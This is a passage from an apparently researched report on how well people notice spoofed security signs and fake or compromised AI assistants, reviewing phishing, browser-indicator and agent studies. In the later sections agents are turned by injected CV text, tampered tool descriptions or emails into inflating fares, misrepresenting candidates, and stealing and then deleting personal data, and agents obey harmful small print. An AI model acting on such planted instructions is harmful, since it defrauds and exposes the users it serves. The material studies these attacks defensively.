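| Android Protected Confirmation | Intact secure hardware; a service that checks the signed text | Malware that alters the text or approves it, even from the kernel | A user who approves the wrong text |

### False password windows on a web page

Most of these designs require the user to do or notice something. Bravo-Lillo and colleagues tested how people manage when they have no key press to rely on. Early in 2012, they recruited 504 people through Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks, and paid them a dollar each to review three online games. The researchers secretly ran the third site, which displayed a copy of the Windows or Mac password window inside the web page, usually under the pretext of installing software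 from Microsoft or Apple.

The researchers couldn't legally test the passwords, so they asked participants whether they were real. They then asked anyone who said no for permission to collect what that person had typed, which gave participants who had lied a good reason to admit it.

In all, 142 people typed something into the password box, and 95 of them, nearly a fifth of all participants, admitted it was their real password. The copies of the UAC prompt were the most effective, fooling 57 of the 192 people assigned to them. In a follow-up with 199 new participants, one version of that prompt fooled 41.

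A genuine UAC prompt dims the whole screen, the one signal that is supposed to distinguish it from a fake. The researchers' copy didn't dim the screen, because a web page can dim only its own area and they thought a half-dimmed screen would look odd. Close to a third of the people in those groups still typed their password.

Many of those who didn't enter their password hadn't recognized the trick either. Of the 356 asked for their reasons, 173 thought the window might be an attempt to steal their password, and 209 worried that the software might harm their computer. About half didn't know which username and password to enter.

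One Mac user found a reliable test by opening Exposé, a Mac feature that spreads out all the open windows, and seeing that the password request wasn't a window of its own. This worked as an improvised attention key because it made the operating system show which windows were real. Others noticed that the false window was off-centre or that the username was missing, but a more careful attacker would have corrected both.

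The rates may be too high. Participants knew that a university was running the survey and may have assumed that it wouldn't send them anywhere dangerous. The researchers also cite a real campaign of false virus warnings that succeeded on only about 5% of the machines that displayed it. But the copies contained mistakes, such as "Username" where Windows has "User name", and the researchers expected a real attacker to make fewer of them.

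### Will people press the key?

Libonati, McCune and Reiter (2011), in *Usability Testing a Malware-Resistant Input Mechanism*, studied the habit by testing versions of Bumpy, a system that protects passwords on a computer infected with malware. The user types @@ before the password, and a small protected module then captures the keystrokes before the operating system can read them. A separate device, the trusted monitor, beeps and shows which website will receive the password.

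For about four months, 85 students at the University of North Carolina logged in to a course website. Sixteen used an ordinary password, and the others used the original Bumpy or one of three new designs. The students knew that simulated attacks were coming. They could win up to $150, but would get less if they gave away any of their password.

The attacks began after six weeks. In some, the trusted monitor failed to respond or showed the address of a rival university. In others, the login page appeared with the @@ already typed in, so students might think they could start typing the password right away. Later, the researchers also began warning students after each mistake. The table shows how much of their password students in each group typed, on average, where malware could have read it.

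| What the student did before typing the password | Leaked with no active attack | Leaked during active attacks | Leaked during active attacks, after warnings | Average login time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Typed @@ and checked the monitor | 4% | 18% | 12% | 9.2 seconds |
| Double-clicked the password box and checked the monitor | 3% | 41% | 18% | 8.6 seconds |
| Typed a code chosen for that website, with no monitor | 12% | 43% | 29% | 6.3 seconds |
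| Typed @@ and two digits shown on the monitor | 6% | 25% | 4% | 11.5 seconds |

The low figures without an active attack show that students learned to press the key almost every time. An ordinary login took 4.4 seconds and would have exposed the whole password to the same malware.

Averages understate the risk, though, because one lapse is enough to expose a password. Libonati and colleagues also recorded each student's worst login in the attack phase. In that login, the average student leaked 49% of the password with the original design, 43% with the two digits, and around 70% with the other designs.

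The pre-typed code is the attack most like an imposter agent's, since the false page enters the code for the user. Students who had no monitor leaked 53% of their password on average, while those who typed @@ and used the monitor leaked only 5% or 6%. The students with the monitor expected a beep and a fresh display before they typed, and neither came. The difference between the groups was statistically significant, unlike many others in the study.

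Each group had fewer than 20 students, and the "separate" monitor was a small window on the course website. The students also had a demonstration, walk-through instructions and a chance to win a prize, so a busy person paying an invoice would probably do worse.

### A permanent indicator on the phone

The problem is slightly different on phones, because one app usually fills the screen and a malicious app can put its own window on top. Malware called Svpeng waited for people to open Google's app store and then covered it with a false request for card details.

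In 2015, Bianchi and colleagues proposed a permanent indicator in the navigation bar at the bottom of an Android phone. It showed a lock and the name of the app's developer, next to a small picture that the phone's owner had chosen. Other apps couldn't find out which picture it was, so a fake navigation bar would probably have the wrong one.

In a test of the indicator, 308 people used a simulated phone in their browser and opened the Facebook app four times. The app was real in two of the attempts. In another, a perfect copy covered the app and the indicator was missing. In the remaining one, the copy filled the entire screen and drew a false indicator with the wrong picture. After each attempt, participants had to decide whether they had used the real app.

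| Group | Detected the copy with no indicator | Detected the copy with the wrong picture | Judged all four correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary Android (99 people) | 19% | 17% | 2% |
| Indicator, no explanation (93 people) | 65% | 76% | 54% |
| Indicator, with an explanation and a warning of attacks (116 people) | 69% | 74% | 57% |

The indicator clearly helped, while the explanation made no significant difference. Conditions were favourable, since participants had picked their picture minutes earlier and were repeatedly asked whether the app was real, so they knew what to look for. Even so, about a quarter of those with the indicator misjudged the real app at least once.

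An indicator also has to be accurate at every moment. Fernandes, Chen and colleagues found in *Android UI Deception Revisited* that this one checked the screen only about once a second. A malicious app with no special privileges could show a fake keyboard for 0.4 seconds between checks, capture a tap and disappear. The user would notice that a letter was missing and type it again.

The malicious app could work out when the next check was due by reading a log of messages between programs, which Android then left open to every app. In a six-hour automated test, 92% of its false keyboards escaped detection, compared with about 49% without the log. Android later restricted access to the log. Fernandes and colleagues proposed a stronger fix in which the system prevents any other app from drawing over the one in use, so the user needs to check the indicator only once.

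### The imposter never asks for the key

A secure attention key protects only the people who press it, and an imposter has no reason to ask them to. This mattered less at the Windows NT login screen, where users had to press Ctrl+Alt+Del to log in and so formed the habit. Users don't form that habit from requests that arrive in the middle of a task. The bookkeeper who sees a fake login page in her sidebar won't notice that the key press is missing unless she has learned to always expect it.

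An attacker can also give the user a false reason for the missing step. Libonati and colleagues considered a fake notice saying that a new version of Bumpy typed the code automatically, but they did not test it because the results would depend so much on the wording. A fake AI agent would be well suited to this deception because it can answer the user's questions about the change.

Bravo-Lillo and colleagues suggest combining an attention key with a secret picture that the user expects to see after pressing it. A user waiting for the picture is harder to talk out of pressing the key, and one who doubts the picture can press the key to check. The students who waited for the monitor's beep are some evidence for this. But the researchers also think that no such procedure will protect people while legitimate software keeps asking for the same password in other ways. Short trials can't show whether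 the combination works, because the habits it depends on take a long time to form.

For approvals, the bank can avoid the problem by refusing every payment that lacks a signed confirmation from trusted hardware. A fake agent then gains nothing by leaving the confirmation out. It can still collect passwords and give bad advice, and the user's own habits remain the main defence against those.

### Summoning an assistant

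People already summon AI assistants with a spoken word, a button or a key, but some of these would work much better as attention keys than others.

A wake word is the weakest, because no system can reserve a sound for itself. In 2017 a Burger King television advert set off Google Home speakers in viewers' houses. On a phone or computer, any program with access to the microphone may also hear the word and could try to answer in the assistant's voice. The malicious Alexa and Google skills described earlier exploited the same uncertainty about who was listening once a conversation had started.

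The iPhone's side button comes much closer. Holding it down opens Siri, and the press goes to the operating system, not to the app on the screen. But this gives users assurance only about the assistant assigned to the button, not about other agents they open by tapping an icon. On many Android phones, holding the power button opens whichever assistant app is selected in the settings, so if someone has installed and selected a fake assistant, the button will open it.

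The Copilot key on newer Windows keyboards works more like a shortcut than a dedicated key. It sends an ordinary combination of Shift, the Windows key and F23, which key-remapping programs can catch and redirect. Windows also lets the owner assign the key to another app. By contrast, Windows receives Ctrl+Alt+Del before any other program does.

Even a perfectly reserved button would prove only which panel had opened. Someone else could still control the panel's contents, as the flaw in Chrome's Gemini panel showed.

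## Do people notice the signs browsers use to show who they are dealing with?

The browser draws the tabs, buttons and address bar, which developers call the browser chrome, and the website supplies the page inside. A site can put any words and pictures in its page, but it can't make the real address bar show another site's address. A user who wants evidence that doesn't come from the site therefore has to look at the chrome.

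Many people don't see the boundary between a web page and the browser's own controls, called the chrome. In *Why Phishing Works* (Dhamija, Tygar and Hearst, 2006), some of the people interviewed thought a padlock mattered more inside the page than in the chrome, although anyone can put a picture of a padlock in a page. Browsers also blur the boundary by displaying the favicon, a small icon that the site supplies, among their own controls.

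### A picture of a browser window

A web page can display any image, including a picture of a browser window whose address bar shows whatever address the attacker wants. Dhamija and Tygar named the underlying problem the "general purpose graphics property". In CommerceNet's summary, a phishing site can display anything that a legitimate site can. The real address bar still shows the attacker's address, but the user is looking at the fake window below it.

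In *Trusted Paths for Browsers*, Ye and Smith (2002) built a working imitation of a browser's controls. They first tried to cover the real address bar and padlock with their own pictures, but this failed. They then opened a new window with all the browser's controls turned off and drew copies of them, with working buttons. Clicking the fake padlock brought up the certificate a careful user would expect, although the connection was not encrypted and everything the user typed went to the researchers' server as plain text.

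They explain the weakness by treating the browser as two functions. One displays a page's content, and the other displays status information about the page and its server. An attacker can deceive the user whenever the content of one page can look to the user like the status of another. To prevent this, content and status must never look alike, and the status display must never be blank, because users may not notice that something is missing.

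Browsers later stopped letting sites hide the address bar, so attackers now usually draw the entire fake window inside the page. In 2022 a researcher known as mr.d0x published templates for this technique, called "browser in the browser". Buttons such as "Sign in with Google" normally open a small separate window, so a fake one doesn't seem out of place. In November 2025 the security company Push Security reported that Sneaky2FA, a phishing kit that criminals pay to use, had added fake Microsoft login windows that matched the victim's browser and operating system.

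A user can tell that such a window is fake by trying to drag it past the edge of the page, since only a real window can move beyond it, but people rarely drag login windows.

### What each sign means

Browsers, add-ons and banks have offered users several signs of a site's identity. Even an accurate sign leaves an imposter some opportunity to deceive users.

| Sign | What it shows | What an imposter can still do |
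|---|---|---|
| Address bar | The address of the page in the current tab | Register a similar address, or draw a false bar in the page |
| Padlock | An encrypted connection to that address | Get a valid certificate for its own address |
| Extended validation | The legal name of the organisation that holds the certificate | Do without it and hope that nobody misses it |
| Security toolbar | An add-on's facts or verdict about the site | Use a site that the add-on doesn't yet recognise |
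| Site image | A picture that the customer chose earlier | Fetch the picture from the real site |

For an ordinary certificate, the issuer checks only that the applicant controls the address, perhaps by sending an email there. For an extended validation certificate, it also checks that the applicant is a registered legal entity. Internet Explorer 7 turned the address bar green for these certificates and displayed the holder's name.

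A legal name can still mislead, since companies in different places can share one. In 2017 the researcher Ian Carroll registered a company in Kentucky called Stripe, Inc., unrelated to the payment company Stripe, and obtained an extended validation certificate in that name.

### Why a relay defeats the site image

In the mid-2000s, Bank of America, Vanguard and others asked customers to choose a picture that the site would show whenever they logged in. After the customer typed a username, the next page showed the picture above the password box. Bank of America told customers that if they recognised their picture, they would "know for sure" that the site was genuine.

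A simple copy of the site would lack the picture. A relay attack can obtain it, using the login steps that Schechter, Dhamija and colleagues (2007), in *The Emperor's New Security Indicators*, describe:

1. The customer arrives at the fake site and types a username.
2. The fake site sends the username to the real bank.
3. The bank doesn't recognise the computer, so it replies with a security question.
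4. The fake site displays the question. The customer answers it, as they would on any new computer.
5. The fake site forwards the answer, and the bank sends back the customer's picture.
6. The fake site displays the picture. The customer recognises it and types the password.

The picture shows that someone gave the bank the right username and answer, but that person may be the attacker. The customer still has to check the address and the padlock to rule out a relay. An AI agent that greeted its user with a secret phrase stored on the provider's servers would have the same weakness.

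Yahoo tied its picture to the user's computer instead of their account, so an attacker couldn't get it by submitting a username. But the picture protected only people who would stop when it was missing.

### Telling fake sites from real ones

Dhamija and colleagues showed 22 students and university staff 20 websites and asked them which were fake. Participants judged an average of 11.6 out of 19 sites correctly, compared with about 9.5 expected from guessing. These figures exclude the last site, which tested a certificate warning.

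The most successful fake site fooled 20 participants. It copied the Bank of the West home page at www.bankofthevvest.com, with two v's in place of the "w". Most participants mentioned the page's content as a reason for trusting it, and two cited an animated bear, which one thought would take a lot of effort to copy. The site also fooled a customer of the bank who had expert knowledge of security and sometimes checked certificates. Another fake displayed a fake address bar and padlock around a copy of PayPal, and about four in five people accepted it.

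Five participants never looked at the parts of the browser around the page, such as the address bar, and they had the five lowest scores for telling genuine sites from fake ones. Participants also rejected genuine sites. More than three-quarters thought a real page of the broker E*Trade was fake. The page had a plain design and an address belonging to another company.

One man judged 18 of the 19 sites correctly. He opened a second window, typed in the addresses himself and compared the results with the sites in the test. He had adopted this habit after a phishing attack on a relative, and it took more work than checking a padlock.

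Security toolbars did not solve the problem either. Wu, Miller and Garfinkel (2006) asked 30 people to play a fictional man's assistant and handle his email, using browsers with a security toolbar. The toolbar showed information or a verdict about each site. Fake sites deceived the participants 34% of the time. Many ignored the toolbar when a page looked convincing, even after the researchers had asked them to pay attention to it.

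### Bank customers using their own passwords

Study participants who know they are looking for fakes are probably more alert than they would be at home. They may also care less about protecting a fictional person's password than their own. Schechter and colleagues designed a study to measure the second effect. They recruited 67 customers of one bank, mostly students, and gave them small tasks that required logging in, such as checking whether the number of pennies in their balance was odd or even.

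One group played a doctor and used a test account. Another played the same doctor but got an extra paragraph about keeping the password safe. The third group used their own accounts. The researchers removed the signs of an encrypted connection from one login, and also removed the customer's picture from the next. At the final login, customers saw a full-page warning with advice to leave the site. The table shows how many typed the password anyway.

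| Group | No sign of encryption | No picture either | Full-page warning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Played a doctor | 18 of 18 | 18 of 18 | 10 of 18 |
| Played a doctor worried about security | 18 of 18 | 17 of 17 | 12 of 17 |
| Used their own account | 27 of 27 | 23 of 25 | 8 of 22 |

The totals fall because the researchers excluded anyone whose behaviour they couldn't confirm. The missing encryption signs didn't lead anyone to withhold a password, and nobody mentioned them when asked about difficulties with the task.

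Instead of the picture, customers saw a notice that the bank was upgrading its "award winning" image feature. The notice misspelled "maintenance". Libonati and colleagues did not test a similar excuse, but here even a clumsy one was enough for all but two people.

The extra paragraph about security didn't help. The customers using their own accounts behaved significantly more securely than the two role-playing groups combined, but the difference between them and the first group alone could have been chance. Role-playing studies may therefore make people look more careless than they are. The result for the site image doesn't depend on role-playing, though, since 92% of the people using their own accounts went on without it.

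Real customers might do better than the participants, who were in a university building that may have felt safe and may have felt obliged to finish in return for their $25. Three people also refused to take part because of privacy concerns, and they might have been among the most careful. But real customers might also do worse, because the participants knew that someone was observing them, which may have made them more careful. The three tests came in a fixed order, so the results don't allow a fair ranking of the signs.

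### False windows and the green address bar

*An Evaluation of Extended Validation and Picture-in-Picture Phishing Attacks* (Jackson, Simon and colleagues, 2007) tested fake browser windows and the new green address bar. Twenty-seven people explored the real sites of PayPal and Bank of the West, then judged whether 12 sites were real or fake. One group saw the green bar at the real sites and read Internet Explorer's help file about it. A second saw the green bar without an explanation, and a third never saw it.

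The false windows had a working padlock and an address bar, and users could drag them within the page. On average, 63% of participants judged them genuine. It made no difference when the false window was blue and the real ones were silver. Most people had trouble seeing the mismatch even when the researchers pointed it out afterwards.

Only three people rejected every false window. Two of them had tried something the imitation didn't support, such as a right click, and the third distrusted all pop-up windows. The first two succeeded by testing the window, as did the Mac user who exposed a false password request by spreading out all the open windows, but a more complete imitation would have passed the two participants' tests.

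The green bar didn't help people recognise false windows or similar addresses, and nobody in the group that was given no explanation of it reported using it. People who had read the help file did worse against false windows than those who never saw the green bar. The file also described the browser's phishing warnings, and several readers concluded that every fake site would trigger one. When no warning appeared, they took that as a good sign and didn't notice that the green bar was missing.

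### Websites that teach people to ignore the signs

Users had reason to disregard missing signs because genuine sites often omitted them. In *Reinforcing bad behaviour*, Stebila (2010) examined the login pages of 125 popular sites and found only five that avoided every misleading practice on his list.

Seventy per cent of the banks displayed a picture of a padlock inside their pages, where it proved nothing. Nineteen sites, including Facebook, encrypted the password when the user submitted it but not the login page itself, so a user who followed the usual advice would have refused to log in. Sixteen sites moved users to a different address to log in. Customers of the Royal Bank of Scotland, for example, typed rbs.co.uk and ended up at rbsdigital.com, the sort of address a phishing site might use.

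Two Australian banks opened their login pages in windows with no address bar. One of them advised customers to check the address in the window's title instead, but the author of a page can put any text there.

Most of these habits are from the web of 2009, and encrypted login pages are now normal. But companies still send people to different web addresses when they log in or pay, so users learn to accept an unfamiliar address in the middle of a task.

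### Signs that an attacker can't copy

If an attacker can copy any fixed sign, the browser could use one that changes unpredictably. Ye and Smith gave orange borders to windows containing only the browser's own material and blue borders to windows with website content. A site could still draw an orange-bordered window inside its page, so the borders also switched at random between a raised and a sunken style, all following the same sequence.

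A web page can't read the random choices, so the border of a false window soon stops matching the others. An attacker has a 50% chance of guessing each choice, and would guess ten in a row correctly about once in a thousand attempts. In practice the real borders changed up to a second apart, which the researchers thought made the changes easier to notice. They also added a small reference window that kept changing when a browser fault froze the rest.

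Seven volunteers tried the system. Without the reference window, everyone except the two computer experts mistook a false orange border that didn't change for a real one. With the reference window, five of the seven rejected that border, and all seven spotted one that changed out of step. But the researchers had explained the signs and asked everyone to watch each window for ten seconds. People had also practised by the time they took the tests with the reference window, which came second. Jackson and colleagues accept that designs of this kind can solve the problem completely, but think users might see the changes to the interface as unnecessary.

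Under Dhamija and Tygar's proposal, Dynamic Security Skins, users would recognise a picture instead. Schneier on Security's *Security Skins* describes a special browser window used only for usernames and passwords. The browser lays a photograph chosen by the user across the whole window, including the text boxes. The photograph stays on the user's computer, so a relay can't fetch it from the bank.

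The proposal also lets the user check the website. During the login, the browser and the server each calculate an abstract pattern, or "skin", for that transaction. The browser displays its pattern in the password window, and the server displays its own in the web page (Galexia, 2007). If the patterns don't match, the user shouldn't continue.

In an interview, *To combat phishing, change browser design philosophy*, Dhamija argued that users couldn't ignore the photograph because it appeared where they typed the password. But the banks' pictures appeared just above the password box, and almost everyone in the later study typed a password even when the pictures were missing. A fake site can also avoid the special window and show an ordinary password box, just as an imposter avoids asking the user to press a secure attention key. No major browser adopted either design.

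### Why browsers removed the green name and the padlock

*Rethinking Connection Security Indicators* (2016), by Google researchers Felt, Reeder and colleagues, surveyed 1,329 Chrome users about the browser's everyday security symbols immediately after they had visited a website. Of the 733 asked about the green padlock, almost all connected it with security, but only 13% mentioned identity. Of the 596 asked about the white symbol for an unencrypted page, only about a fifth described the page as not secure, and a few thought the symbol meant the page was secure.

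These people were probably better informed than most. Many had found the survey through technology news sites, and 90% were men. The researchers then tested forty icons and several short labels with thousands of other people, but no combination of shape and colour was clearly best. They kept the green padlock for encrypted pages, partly because people already looked for it, and chose a black circle and a red triangle for less secure connections, and Chrome adopted the new set.

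Browsers dropped the company name from extended validation before the other older signs. Thompson, Shelton and colleagues (2019), in *The Web's Identity Crisis*, removed it for a portion of Chrome's users and compared their behaviour with everyone else's. The experiment was far larger than any earlier one and covered people's normal browsing. Most measures of behaviour didn't change. The team also surveyed people on 14 versions of the name and address displays, and none significantly improved their understanding of a login page's identity or security.

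The field experiment used genuine sites, so it didn't measure how many people a fake site would deceive. But visitors to a fake site would also see no company name, and the users in the experiment mostly carried on as usual when the name was missing. Later in 2019, Chrome and Firefox moved the company name out of the address bar and into a panel that users had to open. Google said the name didn't protect people as intended, took up valuable space and could be confusing.

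The padlock lasted longer, but in 2018 Google announced that it would gradually remove Chrome's positive signs, so that users could assume a page was secure unless the browser marked it otherwise. Encryption had become normal, and criminals had adopted it too. *It builds trust with the customers* (von Zezschwitz, Chen and Stark, 2022) cites a figure from the security company PhishLabs that 82.7% of phishing attacks used certificates by early 2021. With a certificate, attackers could get the browser to show a real padlock on a phishing page.

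Von Zezschwitz and colleagues asked 1,880 people about the padlock and showed them an unfamiliar online plant shop. Only 11% gave the padlock its intended meaning and nothing more. Another 59% gave the intended meaning but added others, for example that it was safe to enter data on the site or that the site respected their privacy.

Of the people who saw a padlock, 44% mentioned it when judging the shop, and 89% of those would have continued with their order. Of the people who saw no padlock, about a quarter noticed it was missing, and only around a fifth of those who noticed would have continued. Nobody stopped in the bank study, perhaps because the bank's customers were trying to finish a task on a site they already trusted, whereas the people here had been asked to consider whether an unknown shop was safe.

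In September 2023, Chrome on computers replaced the padlock with an icon of two sliders, like those on a settings menu. Google explained that people mistook the padlock for a sign that a site was trustworthy, and that few realised they could click on it. The new icon opens the same panel of information. In the plant shop study, though, opening such a panel made people more trusting whichever icon they had seen, so a dishonest shop with a valid certificate would benefit too.

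### Can training make up the difference?

Ye and Smith's volunteers learned to read the borders within an hour, even those who had never heard of encrypted connections. But remembering a sign during a lesson is easier than checking it months later while doing other work.

A large recent trial found little lasting benefit from phishing training. Ho, Mirian and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Efficacy of Phishing Training in Practice*, sent ten simulated phishing campaigns to more than 19,500 employees of an American healthcare organisation over eight months. Employees who fell for a message received one of several kinds of training, or none. On average, the trained employees' failure rate was only 1.7 percentage points lower than that of untrained employees. Having recently completed the organisation's annual security course made no significant difference.

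Most people spent very little time on the training page, so the result partly reflects people not reading the lessons. The trial also tested emails and links, not browser signs. Still, the participants were employees doing their real jobs, and the trial gives little reason to expect a yearly lesson about address bars to work better.

### Warnings that interrupt

Browser makers have had much more success with warnings that block the page. A user can easily overlook a missing padlock, but must choose to continue past a full-page warning.

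In *You've Been Warned* (2008), Egelman, Cranor and Hong compared browser warnings that block a page with warnings that appear beside it. They sent simulated phishing emails to 60 people. Of those who saw a blocking warning, 79% heeded it. Only one person heeded a non-blocking warning.

Akhawe and Felt (2013) found that warnings were also effective in ordinary use, with data on more than 25 million warnings in Chrome and Firefox. Users continued past about a quarter of Chrome's warnings of malware or phishing, and about a tenth of Firefox's. For faulty certificates, they continued past 70% of Chrome's warnings and a third of Firefox's. Many of those faults are harmless mistakes by legitimate sites, so people learn that continuing usually does no damage. Firefox could also remember that a user had accepted a site and stop warning them about it.

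The smaller studies found similar results, with some qualifications. In Jackson and colleagues' test, addresses that differed slightly from the real ones deceived people 48% of the time without a warning and 11% with one. But the addresses with a warning imitated PayPal and the others imitated Bank of the West, so the warning may not explain the whole difference. When the browser blocked a site, nobody judged it genuine. A warning that interrupts people can also fail if it looks routine. In Dhamija and colleagues' study, 15 of the 22 participants clicked "OK" on a certificate warning without reading it.

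Wording and layout matter as well. In 2015, Felt's team redesigned Chrome's certificate warning to make the safe choice much more prominent, and nearly 30% more of all users turned back. Most people still didn't understand the threat. This may be acceptable for a warning, because someone can leave a dangerous page without understanding why it is dangerous.

A browser can interrupt the user only when it has detected a problem. It relies largely on lists of reported sites to detect phishing, and it checks certificates with a test that either passes or fails. A fake sidebar on the bookkeeper's screen might not trigger either warning, because the page behind it is genuine, its certificate is valid and the address bar is correct.

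## Do people notice when an AI agent is fake or has been turned against them?

If the browser doesn't warn the bookkeeper about a fake sidebar, she has to notice it herself from what the assistant says and does. Few studies have tested how well people notice such things with AI agents, and the largest looked at genuine agents under an attacker's influence. Nobody seems to have tested a convincing copy of an AI agent on people who believed they were using the original.

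### Working with a compromised agent

In *Are You Sure?*, Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) observed 303 people using HAT-Lab, a simulated workplace in which an AI agent helps with everyday and professional tasks. Each person worked through three of nine scenarios. In every scenario, the researchers had planted an attack that turned the agent against its user, and they told participants only afterwards.

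In the hiring scenario, invisible text in one candidate's CV made the agent overstate that person's qualifications. In the travel scenario, someone had tampered with the description of a taxi firm's booking tool, so the agent added $10 to a rival firm's fare. The email agent obeyed a message telling it to collect personal details from other emails, send them to the attacker and delete the evidence.

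After the tasks, the researchers asked participants whether anything in the agent's output had seemed unusual or questionable. Those who answered "Yes" or "Unsure" counted as perceiving the attack, and those who also correctly described how it worked counted as identifying it. Among participants who had seen only a general disclaimer at the start, 8.6% perceived an attack and 2.7% identified it.

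The 8.6% matters more for someone about to pay an invoice, because a vague suspicion may be enough to make them stop and check. This count is generous because it includes people who were merely unsure. The paper describes it as a share of participants, but it seems to be a share of tasks. Elsewhere the paper reports that 85 of the 303 people, or 28%, perceived an attack, presumably in at least one of their three tasks. The paper also gives two sets of group sizes, so small differences between groups deserve little weight.

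That caution applies to the finding about technical experts, who perceived 6.8% of attacks with the disclaimer, compared with 9.6% for everyone else. The gap could easily be chance. When the agent recommended a malicious software package, the experts noticed none of the attacks, while the others noticed 8.1%. Li and colleagues suggest that experts check the quality of the agent's work but trust the process behind it. The result for education is firmer. People with a master's degree or doctorate perceived 4.6% of attacks, compared with 10.7% for people with less education.

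Participants' confidence in their ability to spot problems made no difference to whether they noticed attacks. Those who put little trust in the agent's answers during a task noticed 23% of attacks, while those who trusted the answers more noticed 7%. Distrust may have helped people notice attacks, but noticing something odd could also have caused the distrust.

HAT-Lab tests compromised agents, not imposters. Participants used the intended agent, and nobody asked them to judge whether it was genuine. An imposter could make the same small changes to a fare or an account number, and people would probably miss those too. But an imposter might also have to request a login or appear in an odd part of the screen, and the study has no evidence on whether people would notice those signs.

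### Which warnings helped

The researchers gave each participant one of three warnings. One was a disclaimer that appeared once, and only 24% of the people who received it noticed it. A small reminder beside every reply raised the share of attacks that participants noticed to 20%. An alert that interrupted the work when the agent produced something suspicious raised it to 25%, though how much the alert helped depended heavily on the task.

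| Task | Attacks perceived with the disclaimer | Attacks perceived with the interrupting alert |
|---|---|---|
| Writing a cover letter | 6.3% | 40% |
| Searching the web | 9.8% | 50% |
| Choosing transport for a trip | 7.9% | 15% |
| Handling email | 9.3% | 15% |

Li and colleagues attribute the pattern to how much work it takes to check the answer. A reader can quickly see that a cover letter has a strange spelling, but checking a fare means looking it up somewhere else. Paying an invoice is more like checking a fare, because the bookkeeper would have to find the roofing firm's account number without relying on the agent.

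Reminders and alerts also increased trust in the agent among many people who still missed the attack. One said the alert had "improved my overall sense of safety". An imposter could exploit this by displaying its own security notices, and it would have no reason to display a genuine alert about itself.

More than 90% of the people who perceived an attack with the reminder or the alert said they would be more cautious in future. The researchers therefore propose training people with simulated attacks, much as pilots train in flight simulators. But participants stated this intention minutes after the experience, and the researchers did not follow up with them. Ho and colleagues' trial of phishing training gives reason to doubt that the caution would last.

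### Why people watch an agent less closely than an email

When people receive a suspicious email they didn't ask for, they first ask whether it is safe. When they have delegated a task to an agent, they first ask, as Li and colleagues put it, "Is this done?" The user chose the agent, gave it the job and wants the result, so any deception comes from their own helper rather than a stranger. One participant admitted missing the risk alerts because they were concentrating on solving the problem.

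The argument is plausible, but HAT-Lab had no group that received the same deception by email, so it can't show how much difference delegation makes. People also miss signs of deception when no agent is involved, like the bank customers who typed their passwords when their security picture was missing.

In a smaller experiment, reported in *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents*, Tang, Chen and colleagues (2025) gave 22 people 16 tasks on websites with manipulative designs, such as a box already ticked to share personal data. Each person did eight tasks alone and supervised OpenAI's Operator agent on the other eight. People noticed fewer of the tricks when supervising. They followed the agent's path through the site and ignored the rest of the page, and one participant never saw the products the agent hadn't clicked.

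Yet supervised tasks mostly turned out better, with people avoiding the trick more often in ten of the 16 tasks, equally often in four and less often in two. They tended to stop the agent whenever it did something unexpected, such as accepting terms and conditions without scrolling through them, and so escaped tricks they hadn't recognised. But participants were watching recordings, so stopping the agent had no consequences. They might have let it carry on if a real payment had been due.

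This kind of caution depends on the agent doing something visibly strange. A fake sidebar can behave exactly as the user expects until it asks for a bank login, which by then looks like one more step in the task the user started. Shome, Krishnan and Das (2026), in *Why Johnny Can't Use Agents*, watched 31 people use two commercial agents and concluded that such agents "presume trust without establishing credibility". An imposter that offers no evidence of its identity would therefore seem normal to people used to genuine agents.

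### People fall for many of the same traps as agents

Products often rely on a person to catch the agent's mistakes, which works only if the person would notice what the agent missed. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tested this in *The Obvious Invisible Threat* by giving 39 people and six agents the same tasks on copies of real websites, including airlines and government services, that had been altered to contain traps. The table shows how often four of the traps worked on people and on three of the agents.

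| Trap | People | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | GPT-4o | Operator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A privacy policy with harmful instructions in the small print | 90% | 74% | 67% | 18% |
| A form asking for private data the task didn't need | 74% | 77% | 23% | 8% |
| A link to a phishing page | 38% | 38% | 38% | 0% |
| A link that repeatedly froze the page | 10% | 18% | 13% | 0% |

The researchers also tested preselected paid subscriptions and emotional appeals to subscribe, but the paper's text and table disagree about how many people fell for them. Operator's figures were low, but it often stopped, and it finished only about half the tasks or fewer. All these agents date from early 2025 or before, so the results for humans should stay relevant longer than those for the agents.

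People and agents reached the same outcome for different reasons. The agents read the small print and obeyed it, while 38 of the 39 people accepted the policy, most of them probably without reading it. Using a fictional person's details may have made participants careless, although the instructions asked them to protect that person's privacy.

The study used a hostile website and a genuine agent, so it provides no direct evidence on whether people can recognise a fake agent. It still weakens the case for human supervision as a safeguard, because a user who would have typed a credit score into an airline's booking form is unlikely to object when an agent does it.

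### The missing test of a fake assistant

SquareX showed that an extension can copy an assistant's sidebar, but did not measure how many people would believe the copy. No published study appears to have given unwarned users a fake sidebar or a cloned chatbot and counted how many noticed, so the share who would be fooled is unknown. The studies of browser signs suggest that many would be, but they tested websites, not conversational assistants.

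The closest test involved a voice assistant. In *Alexa, Who Am I Speaking To?* (Major, Huang and colleagues, 2019), 237 people listened to recordings and were asked whether each message came from Amazon's own system or from a skill imitating it. One fake message claimed that the device had lost its Wi-Fi connection and told the user to hold down a button, which would have started a reset. Of those who heard it, 88.6% thought it was real.

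Some participants insisted that they had heard the message before, which was impossible because the researchers had made it up. Others reasoned that Alexa might plausibly give a Wi-Fi warning. Alexa used the same voice for Amazon's functions and for other companies' skills, so participants couldn't tell the two apart by sound. Experience didn't help either, as 92.7% of owners who had used Alexa several times a day for at least a year believed the message.

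Participants had some sense of what Alexa would not do. Most correctly thought that nobody could change an Amazon password by voice. A firm rule like this could expose an imposter that breaks it, even if the imposter sounds genuine. But participants only judged recordings. At home, they might have been less suspicious, or might have noticed that the Wi-Fi was working.

*Malicious LLM-Based Conversational AI Makes Users Reveal Personal Information* (Zhan, Carrillo and colleagues, 2025) describes another experiment, in which 502 people talked directly with chatbots, some of which had instructions to draw out personal details. Those chatbots obtained significantly more personal information than ordinary ones did. The most effective approach used the social side of conversation without making people feel much at risk. The chatbots didn't pose as a product that participants already used, so the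 trial measures what an imposter could extract once accepted, not whether users would accept it.

### Can questions unmask an imposter?

A suspicious user can question an agent, which isn't possible with a padlock. In *RogueAI*, Candussio, Ballarin and colleagues (2026) turned this into a game at an Italian science festival. Players knew that one of two chatbots, both running on GPT-4.1, had permission to lie. They could ask each chatbot up to four questions before choosing which one to shut off.

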